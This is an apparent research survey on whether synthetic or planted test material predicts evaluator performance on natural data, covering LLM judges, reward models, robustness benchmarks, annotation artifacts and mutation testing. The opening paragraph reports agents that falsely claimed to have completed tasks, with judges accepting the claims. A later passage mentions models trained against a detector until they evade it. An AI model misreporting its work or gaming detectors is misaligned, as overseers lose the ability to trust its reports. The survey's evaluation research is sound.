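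The judge often made mistakes by accepting the agent's own account of what it had done. In one trajectory, the agent failed to apply a search filter but wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge agreed. In another, the user wanted to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart but stopped without buying it, and the judge described it as purchased. Someone planting errors in successful trajectories could easily think to change the cereal but not to make the agent stop early and report success.

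Newer judges make different mistakes. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested several on 292 of the trajectories. Claude Opus 5.5 had 89.3% precision and 54.3% recall, while GPT-5.6 with reasoning had 81.1% and 65.2%. Like the programs, they rarely accept a failure but miss many successes. Opus 5.5 misses successes partly because of where the cut-off lies. Its AUROC is 0.933, so its scores separate successes from failures well, and a lower cut-off would recover more successes but also accept more failures.

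Simpler judges are sometimes more accurate. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that a simple judge using GPT-5-mini was 90.8% accurate on 931 trajectories from phone agents. A three-stage judge using the same model processed 20 times as much text and was 87.6% accurate.

### How selection makes natural sets less natural

Testers rarely keep everything they collect, and they often keep only hard items because a test on which every evaluator scores 99% can't separate good evaluators from bad ones. But hard items alone can't show how often failures happen, so Sheahan and Carroll used a random sample of WildChat instead of picking out difficult prompts.

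Hard items can also distort comparisons. Suppose evaluators A and B each miss 100 of 1,000 real errors, including 50 that both miss. If the tester keeps only the 100 errors that A missed, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, although they catch the same number of errors in the full set. AdvGLUE had the same problem with its synthetic items, since its filter kept only those that particular models had got wrong.

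Keeping only the items on which labellers agree removes ambiguous cases, but it doesn't remove all the wrong labels. Kohli gave nine LLM judges 1,000 pairs of sentences, including a third on which people disagreed a lot. The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs, and their verdict matched the human majority on 290 of these, or 90.9%. A tester who kept only the unanimous items would lose two-thirds of the set and still have 29 labels that contradict the human majority. These errors favour evaluators that resemble the judges, because a new evaluator is marked right for making the same mistake and wrong for siding with the human majority. The factuality items in RewardBench 2 carry a similar risk, because their labels depend on two LLM judges agreeing.

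Some testers collect errors from user complaints, which leaves out errors that users didn't notice or mention. Potts and Sudhof's labellers found some kind of failure in 62,557 of 100,000 WildChat conversations. In 79% of these the user gave no sign of a problem, in 12% the user's reaction clearly showed the failure, and the rest were mixed. The 79% is partly due to the 63% of all conversations that had only one user message, and so couldn't include a complaint about the reply. But even in longer conversations, users gave no sign of a problem for half of the failures. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often see that the code doesn't work. A set made from complaints would therefore contain too many coding errors and too few confident falsehoods that users believed.

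Potts and Sudhof also left out conversations tagged in WildChat as adversarial or explicit. That was reasonable for a study of ordinary use, but a safety test with the same filter would lose many of the prompts it needs.

Natural sets also become outdated as models change. When Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 of the WildChat prompts, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. The mix of problems changed too. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the number of replies that drifted off topic fell from 74 to none, while the number that delivered more than the user wanted rose from 344 to 558. An evaluator that does well on the recorded replies may therefore be good at finding problems that current models rarely have. Collecting new replies to the same prompts only partly solves this, because the prompts still show what people asked chatbots in 2023 and 2024.

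The best source of current prompts and outputs is a developer's own traffic, but privacy rules keep most of it inside the company. Sheahan and Carroll could compare WildChat with recent ChatGPT conversations, roughly 200,000 or more for each model, but they published only aggregate figures. Outside researchers have to rely on people who agree to share their conversations. Those people may keep their most sensitive questions for a chatbot whose conversations aren't published, and only the developer can check how much difference that makes.

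## What did earlier robustness research find?

Researchers have compared artificial and real test material since at least 2017, mostly in studies of robustness. They wanted to know whether a model that does well on its usual test still does well after a distribution shift, which is a change in its inputs. A shift is synthetic if someone modifies existing inputs, for example by adding typos to sentences or blur to photographs. It is natural if the inputs are unmodified but come from a different source, such as Reddit posts instead of Wikipedia articles.

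Some of these studies train a model on modified inputs and check whether it then performs better on real ones. Others test many models on both kinds of input and check whether the results agree. Only the second design shows directly whether synthetic items make a good test, because a set of edits can be poor training material and still reveal what a model gets wrong. Both designs concern the inputs a model receives, whereas reward models and lie detectors have to judge outputs, so the results apply to them only by analogy.

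### Typos in machine translation

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested translation systems on texts with different kinds of error. A program made keyboard typos by replacing one letter in each word with a neighbouring key, so that "noise" might become "noide". The human errors were real misspellings. The table shows one French-to-English system's BLEU scores after training on different kinds of text. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100.

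| Training text | Test: clean text | Test: keyboard typos | Test: human errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.54 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.49 | 38.88 | 16.86 |
| Human errors | 28.77 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
| Mix of scrambled words, keyboard typos and human errors | 36.97 | 35.25 | 31.77 |

Training on keyboard typos almost eliminated the damage from keyboard typos but did not reduce the damage from human errors. Training on human errors helped with those errors but not with keyboard typos, and it lowered the score on clean text by nearly 14 points. A simpler system that represents a word by averaging its letters showed the same pattern. Training on keyboard typos raised its score on human errors only from 12.58 to 13.16, while training on human errors raised it to 27.49.

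The programs that generated the synthetic errors did not produce two common kinds of human error. Of about 40 German human errors the researchers examined, 34% were phonetic spellings, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% left out letters.

The human errors were real misspellings, but a program inserted them into the test text. The researchers had no collection of misspelled texts with translations, so they compiled lists of misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history and from language learners' writing. The program then replaced every word that had a listed misspelling. This changed about 41% of the words in the French test, far more than most writers would get wrong. Because the number and position of the errors were artificial, these items are synthetic perturbations made from natural material.

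The system trained on clean text did worse on keyboard typos than on human errors, but this doesn't show which kind is harder, because every word had a typo while the lookup method put human errors in fewer than half. The method also drew training and test errors from the same lists, so some misspellings appeared in both. This overlap may explain part of the benefit of training on human errors.

Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, showed that better synthetic errors do help. During training, their program left 60% of words unchanged and randomly deleted, added or replaced a letter, or swapped two neighbouring letters, in each of the others. They then tested the systems on human errors, again inserted from lists.

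| Translation into English from | Clean test | Human errors, clean training | Human errors, synthetic training | Share of loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 34.20 | 12.49 | 23.34 | 50% |
| French | 39.61 | 11.48 | 19.43 | 28% |
| Czech | 27.48 | 16.64 | 18.91 | 21% |

Deletions mattered most. Leaving them out lowered the German score from 23.34 to 14.96, whereas leaving out swaps lowered it by only 0.27 points. This fits the large share of omissions among the German errors that Belinkov and Bisk examined.

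The gains in the table come from texts in which 25% to 54% of words had errors, the most the lists allowed. When only 2–3% of words had errors, synthetic training changed the scores by between −0.12 and +1.15 points. A test with an unrealistically high error rate can therefore greatly overstate how much a method would help in practice.

Karpukhin and colleagues also tried their method on MTNT, a set of Reddit posts with no artificially added errors. The score rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English and fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French. They called the result preliminary and did not consider the effect significant. Their plausible explanation is that spelling mistakes are not especially common in MTNT, and that the posts are hard to translate because they contain new words, foreign terms, unusual grammar, emoticons and abbreviations such as "catho" for "catholique". Even a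 perfect simulation of typos would miss most of these features.

Recent studies of LLMs have also inserted errors into clean text. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) used more than 40,000 typos from Wikipedia edits. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) simulated typing slips on keyboards for different languages and found noticeable drops in performance in both small and large models. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) found that larger models withstood typos better than smaller ones but still lost accuracy. Newer models may do better, but tests with inserted typos don't measure how any model handles the slang and new words that made MTNT difficult.

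### Altered photographs and new photographs

The largest comparison comes from image classification, where a model names the object in a photograph. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models under 213 conditions. All the models could classify images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

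The synthetic conditions included 38 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and artificial snow. They also included adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to an image to mislead the model. The seven natural shifts used only unmodified images. One was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that other researchers collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. Another was ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes. Four more used video frames.

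A model that is more accurate on the standard test will usually be more accurate on new photographs too, even if nothing has made it more robust. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues defined effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the shifted accuracy expected at a given standard accuracy. The researchers estimated β from models with no special robustness training. Suppose such models score 68% on new photographs when they score 80% on the standard test. A model that scores 80% on the standard test and 71% on the new photographs then has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

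The researchers could now ask whether models that resisted synthetic changes also had effective robustness on natural shifts. The table gives the correlations for four of the natural shifts.

| Natural shift | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust (single video frames) | 0.61 | 0.30 |
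| YTBB-Robust (single video frames) | 0.52 | 0.36 |

No single synthetic change consistently predicted robustness to all the natural shifts. Resistance to corruptions, for example, somewhat predicted a model's performance on video frames but barely predicted its performance on ObjectNet. Only training on larger and more varied data improved robustness to several natural shifts, and it did not always work. One model trained on about 300 times the usual amount of data had an effective robustness of −0.23 points on ImageNetV2.

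Synthetic changes were more useful when they resembled the natural shift. Two of the natural tests checked whether a model was right on every one of several nearly identical video frames. The differences between such frames are small, like the changes in an adversarial attack. Models trained to resist these attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one test and 4.9 on the other, but the training also made models less accurate overall. On the first test, versions of ResNet-50, a common model, were on average 8.5 points less accurate with this training than the same model without it.

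The seventh natural set, ImageNet-A, has the same selection problem as AdvGLUE, because its makers kept only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models with lower standard accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each additional percentage point of ImageNet accuracy came with a gain of at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A model's score therefore depended heavily on whether its standard accuracy was above or below ResNet-50's.

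Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, replied that the choice of corruptions matters. They began with 40 corruptions and measured how much training on one helped with another. They then grouped corruptions with similar patterns into six categories, including blurs, colour distortions and changes in lighting. Finally, they built thousands of synthetic benchmarks from different mixtures and checked how well each predicted how much accuracy 21 models lost on five natural datasets.

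Drawing corruptions from more categories raised the average correlation with the natural sets, even when the number of corruptions stayed the same. Benchmarks of six corruptions averaged 0.668 if the corruptions came from two categories, 0.694 if they came from three and 0.716 if they came from all six. With three corruptions from every category, the average reached 0.748, compared with 0.702 and 0.650 for two existing benchmarks. On ImageNetV2, though, the existing benchmarks had higher correlations, 0.857 and 0.920 against 0.785.

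These correlations look much higher than those of Taori and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Laugros and colleagues used the raw loss of accuracy, without subtracting the loss predicted from a model's standard accuracy. They also tested only 21 models. With a sample that small, a correlation of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.89, so a different set of models might have ranked the benchmarks differently. The evidence for variety is more convincing than the evidence that corruptions can replace new photographs.

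### Old questions about new kinds of text

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) made a similar comparison with text in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. They used SQuAD, a test in which a model reads a Wikipedia passage and finds the answer to a question in it. They made four new test sets of about 8,000 to 10,000 questions each, with passages from Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, Reddit and Amazon reviews. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, including the instructions given to question writers, so that only the source of the passages would differ.

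They then ran more than 100 existing models on the new sets and answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves. The scores are F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one. R² is the share of the variation in models' scores on the new set that a linear fit on their original SQuAD scores explains.

| New passages | Models' average drop | People's average drop | R² |
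|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.99 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 0.90 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 0.89 |

The small drop on new Wikipedia passages suggests that years of competition on SQuAD had not led developers to fit their models to its particular questions. The large drops on Reddit and Amazon can't be due mainly to harder or faulty questions, because people lost only about 3 points. The models are long out of date, but the design is still good because the human scores serve the same purpose as the researchers' own answers to contrast sets.

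Miller and colleagues compared answer types, question grammar and kinds of reasoning, but could not explain the drops. On Reddit, the change in answer types predicted only 2 to 3 points of the 14-point drop, and the kinds of reasoning explained almost none of it. This is a serious difficulty for synthetic tests, because a tester can't write an edit that reproduces a difference nobody has identified.

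The researchers also ran the models on an older synthetic test, in which a program adds a misleading sentence to the passage. The program tries up to five such sentences, and the model's worst result counts. R² was only about 0.73 on this test, and 0.79 when the program picked one of the sentences at random. The misleading sentences therefore changed the order of the models more than any of the new sources did. They may reveal a real weakness, such as one an attacker could use. But the original test already gave a good forecast of which model would do best on Amazon reviews.

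### Counterfactual edits as training data

Contrast sets use small edits for testing, but other researchers have used similar edits for training. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to turn positive film reviews negative and negative ones positive without making unnecessary changes. In the original reviews, "horror" was associated with negative verdicts and "romantic" with positive ones. Adding the edited reviews removed both associations.

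Tests on the edited reviews showed that models relied on such cues. A small neural network trained on original reviews correctly classified 79.3% of original reviews but only 55.7% of edited ones. The accuracy of BERT, a larger language model, fell from 87.4% to 82.2%.

The edits also seemed to help in training. Kaushik and colleagues compared a BERT model trained on 3,400 original reviews with one trained on the same number of reviews, half of them edited. The second model scored higher on unmodified texts from three other sources, with 85.1% against 80.0% on Amazon reviews, 82.9% against 79.3% on Twitter posts and 89.4% against 85.3% on Yelp reviews. However, another BERT model learned to tell edited reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

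The benefit did not carry over to every task. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) used the sentence pairs that Kaushik and colleagues had collected alongside the reviews, which have the same three labels as Kohli's pairs (follows, contradicts or neither). They trained RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on either 8,300 pairs that included the edits or 8,300 ordinary pairs. The edits gave no advantage on sentences from ten new sources. They helped only as an addition to the 1,700 original pairs, since training on the full set worked better than training on those originals alone.

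An edit repeats most of its seed, so it adds less variety than a new example. The set with edits had 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. Training on the edits also made the models worse at handling negation. In one test, a program added "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each pair, which doesn't change the correct verdict. The models trained with edits made more mistakes on this test than those trained on ordinary pairs or on the seeds alone.

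Huang and colleagues nevertheless recommend such edits for testing. They object to using edits as training data because, for about the same effort, people could write new examples from which a model would learn at least as much. A model doesn't have to learn from a test item, so the item's closeness to the seed is an advantage.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains why the training results were disappointing. Suppose a picture shows two children eating pizza, and an editor makes the true statement "The two children are eating" false by changing "eating" to "drinking". Changing "two" to "three" would also have made it false. But because only the verb differs between the true and false statements, a model trained on them may learn that only verbs matter and ignore numbers.

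They demonstrate the effect in a simple mathematical model with two groups of relevant features and one group of irrelevant ones. If the editors change all the relevant features, the model learns to ignore the irrelevant ones, as intended. If they change only the first group, the second looks irrelevant too. Under the paper's assumptions, these partial edits are worse than no edits when the first group carries less than (1 + √13)/6, or about 77%, of the relevant signal.

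The experiments with real sentences fit this account. Using more types of edit improved accuracy on new sources even with the number of examples fixed at 1,400. Edits helped only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples, and stronger models gained less. Edited data raised BERT's accuracy on new sources from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. Joshi and He also found a likely cause of the trouble with negation. Sentences containing words such as "not" were already more often contradictions in the original data, and the editors made this imbalance worse.

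Later work has tried to make the edits more varied. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make larger and looser changes to film reviews. In some settings, these worked better as training data than careful human edits. There is less evidence about current systems, and *COFFEQA* (2026) notes that researchers have paid little attention to counterfactual data for fine-tuning LLMs.

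Joshi and He scored each model on several types of edit, so their experiments are also relevant to testing. The table shows accuracy for models trained on 1,400 sentence pairs. Where the training data includes edits, half of the pairs are seeds and half are edits of the type named.

| Training data | Test: inserted words | Test: replaced words | Test: negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
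| With inserted words | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
| With replaced words | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% |

Training on insertions raised the model's score on inserted words by more than 4 points but lowered its score on negations by 14 points, so a tester who had only one of these types of test material would have reached the opposite conclusion from a tester who had only the other.

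## Can a test be passed by spotting traces in the text?

BERT could distinguish the edited film reviews of Kaushik and colleagues from the originals 77.3% of the time. Detecting an edit did not reveal whether a review was positive or negative, because the edited reviews included both kinds. Many tests of evaluators lack that balance. If all the original answers are right and all the edited ones are wrong, an evaluator can get a perfect score by detecting the edits, without finding any errors.

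### Traces of the writer

The best-known artifacts come from human-written text. SNLI is a large set of sentence pairs based on photo captions. For each caption, a crowd worker wrote three new sentences: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on only the new sentences. Without the captions, it should have done no better than always choosing the most common label, which is right 34.3% of the time, but it was right 67.0% of the time. On MultiNLI, a similar set with more varied texts, it scored about 53%, against a baseline of about 35%.

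The writers' habits made the labels easier to guess. Words such as "nobody" and "no" were signs of a false sentence. "Sleeping" was another, since it contradicts almost any activity, and so was "cat", probably because many of the photos showed dogs. True sentences tended to be short, since deleting words from the caption is a quick way to write one. The instructions may have encouraged some habits, because their sample true sentence contained "animals" and "outdoors", and similar words became signs of a true sentence.

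Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test into items their classifier got right and items it got wrong. The best of three models given both sentences scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. Some items in the second group may be harder for other reasons, so the gap does not show exactly how much of the model's accuracy came from the cues.

LLMs have writing habits too. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) describes the same experiment with LLM-written sentences, and the classifiers again beat the baseline. Classifiers trained on one LLM's sentences did much better on other LLMs' sentences than on SNLI, so using several LLMs to write the sentences may not hide the traces.

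An LLM that edits a text often changes more than the tester asked for. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o lengthen a mostly lower-case answer about video games. GPT-4o also tidied the capitalization and phrasing, and a reward model's score for the answer rose from 0.117 to 0.155. When GPT-4o shortened the answer again, the score fell only to 0.147, so about four-fifths of the rise had come from something other than length.

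Induced outputs carry the same risk. ChatGPT wrote the false samples in *HaluEval* (2023), a test of whether LLMs can recognise made-up statements. The paper describes these samples as highly similar to the true ones, but a classifier can detect differences in word frequency that a reader would not notice.

### Shortcuts in natural outputs

Natural outputs have no editing traces, but good and bad ones often differ in ways that have little to do with the skill under test. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from clinicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers. Claude Opus 5's answer came first in 69.3% of the rankings, so an evaluator that recognised its style and always put it first would match the judges' first choice that often with no medical knowledge. Length was also a cue, since for the same question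 and judge, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. The physicians' review was incomplete, so it is unclear how much the preferences for Opus 5 and for longer answers reflect better content.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested methods for detecting false answers on the ordinary output of two small models. Simple measures of answer length did about as well as much more elaborate methods. Some of the detectors' apparent success came from how the answers were labeled. Many researchers label answers with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer and can therefore count a long but correct answer as false. One detector uses perplexity, which is higher when the model assigned its own words a lower probability. On one set of questions, its AUROC was 0.852 with ROUGE's labels and 0.584 with labels from an LLM judge.

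An evaluator that relies on editing traces will do worse in real use, because those traces exist only in the test. But if a model's wrong answers really are longer, a detector that measures length will catch some of them in real use too. It will stop working when the developer switches to a model with a different style, or trains the model against the detector until it produces short wrong answers. A tester might leave the length shortcut in to forecast results on today's outputs, but has to remove it to find out whether an evaluator can recognise errors.

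### Do judges favour their own writing?

When an LLM judge labels natural outputs, its own style may become a shortcut to those labels. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each favoured their own news summaries over those written by people and by the other models. GPT-4 could identify its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. After further training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90%, and the better a model recognised its summaries, the more it preferred them. They took this as evidence, but not proof, that recognition causes the preference.

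A judge can also choose its own answer because that answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers to separate this from favouritism, and found that much of the self-preference of capable models was legitimate. Even a judge that prefers its own wrong answer may not be showing favouritism, because if it could not solve the problem, it may be unable to tell which answer is right.

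Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and repeated the comparison. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average 62.0% chance of being the better choice. It gave other models' wrong answers 42.7%, so only 19.3 points could be self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control. When the researchers repeated the news-summary experiment, GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summaries than other models' inferior summaries. (GPT-5 had decided which summaries were inferior, so those verdicts may contain errors of their own.)

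Ansari and colleagues studied newer judges with a different method and found a clear effect. They kept the answer fixed and changed the judge, measuring how many places higher a model ranked its own answer than the seven other judges did on average. This bias averaged 1.22 places, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Hiding the models' names made almost no difference. On the same 200 questions, the bias was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown.

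Both results can be right. A model that favours a certain kind of answer will tend to write that kind and to rank it highly, whoever wrote it. Ansari and colleagues would count this as self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues' control would remove some of it, since other models' answers can have the same qualities. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that self-preference disappeared in a blind task with no generated text, which also suggests that the writing causes it. Labelling selections "self" or "other" still shifted the judges' scores, even when the labels were wrong, so hiding authorship remains sensible.

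Whatever the cause, if GPT-5.6 Sol labels a test set that includes its own answers, the labels will be biased towards its style. The simplest precaution is to choose a judge that wrote none of the answers.

### Student and machine solutions

Judges may also find machine-written text easier to assess, whichever model wrote it. For *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 16 student solutions and 16 machine solutions to each of 14 high-school mathematics problems, 224 of each kind. They produced the machine solutions by prompting seven models, mostly small, to solve each problem in the role of a high-school student, with no instruction about mistakes. Experts marked both sets using the same procedure, and the spread of marks was similar. Four LLM judges then marked the solutions using the experts' marking scheme.

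| Judge | Same mark as expert: machine | Same mark as expert: student | Off by 2 or more: machine | Off by 2 or more: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.6% | 37.7% | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 57.8% | 37.9% | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% | 33.9% | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.4% | 25.9% | 43.4% | 48.7% |

All four judges did worse on the students' work. Ambiguous marking rules can't explain such low agreement, because a second expert who re-marked 50 student solutions gave the same mark as the first 82% of the time and never differed by 2 or more points.

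Mao and colleagues tried several remedies. Three other ways of prompting the judge raised the share of large errors on student work from 28.7% to between 31.2% and 34.8%. Exact agreement stayed below 40% for both judges tested when they were shown two marked solutions to the same problem. When 72 inaccurately marked solutions were rewritten in a textbook style with their mistakes intact, the marks for 64 were still off by 2 or more, so untidy presentation was not the only difficulty.

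The researchers argue that machine errors are easier to mark because they are more alike and more predictable. They gave a small language model part of a faulty solution and recorded the highest probability it assigned to any word or symbol in the next step. The average was 0.33 for machine solutions and 0.11 for student solutions. Machine errors also lay 35% closer to their nearest neighbours in an embedding space than student errors did. Some of that closeness comes from the sampling, since seven models supplied all 16 machine solutions to each problem. Without the Qwen models, the figure fell to 15%. These differences are between the two sets as a whole, so they don't establish that predictability made the marking easier.

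Leniency is another possible cause. In one case, the expert gave a student 2 marks out of 14 and Gemini gave 11. Gemini identified the student's algebra mistake but awarded marks for the work that followed from it. The judges' instructions were to credit correct reasoning even if the presentation was poor, and at least two of the alternative prompts kept that instruction. Leniency would cause larger errors on solutions with missing steps, which may be more common among students. A stricter prompt would have tested this explanation.

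A test made of machine solutions would badly mislead someone who plans to use the judge on students' work. If the judge will only assess model outputs, a test made of people's answers could make it look worse than it is.

### Checking a test set for traces

A partial-input baseline, the method behind the SNLI result, is the cheapest check:

1. Hide a part of each item that an evaluator should need, such as the question.
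2. Train a simple classifier to predict the verdict from the rest. Keep all versions of a seed together, either in the training data or in the test data.
3. Compare its accuracy with that of always choosing the commonest verdict.

A high score warrants a closer look but doesn't prove there is an artifact. "Paris is the capital of Italy" is false whatever the question was, so a classifier could legitimately reject it. A low score rules out only the cues that this classifier could learn.

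Deleting the items whose wording reveals their label can create new artifacts. If a tester removes every false sentence containing "no", the word will then appear mostly in sentences with the other two labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the cue across the labels instead, for example by adding true sentences that contain "no".

A second check is to train a classifier to tell edited text from unedited text. The two groups should have the same verdict, or the classifier may succeed by finding the planted errors. A tester could have the editing LLM reword 500 correct answers without changing their content, mix them with 500 untouched correct answers, and see whether a classifier is more than 50% accurate on seeds it has not seen. If it is, the test needs to include correct answers reworded by the same LLM.

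Matching is more useful for natural outputs. Suppose a reward model prefers the correct answer in 80 of 100 pairs, and the correct answer is the longer one in 80 of the pairs. The breakdown might be:

| | Pairs | Reward model is right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is longer | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| Correct answer is shorter | 20 | 8 | 40% |

The reward model scores 80% overall but does worse than guessing on pairs where length is a misleading cue. The tester can keep only pairs of similar length, or include equal numbers of pairs where length is helpful and where it is misleading, which would give an overall score of 65%. Taking both answers from the same model also removes most differences in style between them. RM-Bench, a reward-model benchmark, controls for style by presenting answers in several formats.

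Matching works only for features the tester has thought to measure, and like other kinds of selection, it makes the set less typical of real outputs.

### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues developed RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, to measure how much a reward model responds to one feature of a text. An LLM removes the feature and then, in a second rewrite, puts it back. The comparison is between the two rewrites, so both texts carry the LLM's traces. An invented example with bullet points shows the arithmetic:

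| Version | Reward |
|---|---|
| Original, with bullet points | 2.0 |
| First rewrite, without bullet points | 1.2 |
| Second rewrite, with bullet points again | 1.7 |

The original scores 2.0 and the first rewrite, which removes the bullet points, scores 1.2, so the naive effect is 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8. But the first rewrite also replaced some of the author's wording with the LLM's. The second rewrite restores the bullet points and scores 1.7, so 0.3 of the difference came from other changes. The corrected effect is the difference between the two rewrites, 1.7 − 1.2 = 0.5. If the original has no bullet points, the LLM adds them first and then removes them. The estimate is an average over many responses because the traces in any single pair may not cancel.

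Reber and colleagues tested the double-rewrite method on a case where they knew the answer. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured how much the first letter affected a reward model's score. The effect should be almost zero. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the vowel but not the typos, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would make the vowel appear to lower the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero. Across all the reviews, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added.

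The method assumes that the LLM's unintended changes are the same, on average, in both directions. Suppose the LLM adds bold headings whenever it adds bullet points but leaves them out when it writes plain prose, and the headings raise the reward model's score by 0.2. The second rewrite then has headings and the first does not, so the bullet points account for only 0.3 of the estimated 0.5.

The unintended changes must also affect the reward by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. If typos lower the reward more in a bulleted list than in prose, an estimate of the list's effect from two corrected texts won't hold for texts with typos.

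The method also fails when the feature has no clear meaning for a text. For example, GPT-4o had to make a neutral question about folding clothes positive and then negative again, and it produced a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size".

Reber and colleagues tested real reward models and found much smaller effects of length when they used RATE than when they compared the average scores of long and short responses. Long responses often differ from short ones in other ways too, so some reports of length bias may overstate it. The same caution applies to the 1.31 places in the medical rankings.

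The pairs of rewrites can also serve as test items. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used them to compare reward models and LLM judges with people, on 100 pairs for each of five features. The models preferred responses with lists 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, and the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of those pairs. For vague responses and for jargon, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. LLM judges chose the more flattering response in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half.

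## Do planted errors resemble the errors models make?

A planted error can leave no trace of editing and still be a kind of mistake models rarely make. A test full of such errors covers models' real mistakes poorly. But a planted error that doesn't resemble a real one can be useful if the evaluators that catch it also catch real ones. Software engineers studied this question long before anyone planted errors in chatbot answers.

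### Artificial faults in software

Programmers check software with a test suite, a set of small programs that run the code and compare the results with the expected ones. They can measure how good a suite is with mutation testing, in which a tool makes many copies of the program and puts one small fault in each, such as a changed operator or a deleted line. The suite's score is the share of these copies, called mutants, that it detects.

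Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, compared mutants with 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they checked whether the tests that developers had added or changed to expose it also detected mutants that the older tests had missed. The tests did so for 73% of the faults.

That figure is partly due to new tests that ran code the older tests never reached. Such tests usually detect extra mutants, whatever the fault was. Of the new tests that ran no new code, 59% detected extra mutants.

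The researchers examined the 95 faults that had no matching mutant. Better rules for making mutants could have covered 32 of them. In one of these, a developer had called a function that finds the first dot in a name instead of one that finds the last. For the other 63, more than a sixth of all the faults studied, the researchers could not think of a suitable rule. A suite's mutation score therefore gives no information about whether it would catch faults like these. Even so, suites that detected more mutants were also more likely to detect the real faults, and mutant detection correlated more strongly with real fault detection than the amount of code a suite runs did.

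*How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) graded how closely 32,002 mutants matched 144 real faults. About half of the faults had at least one strongly matching mutant, but only about 10% of the mutants strongly matched any fault.

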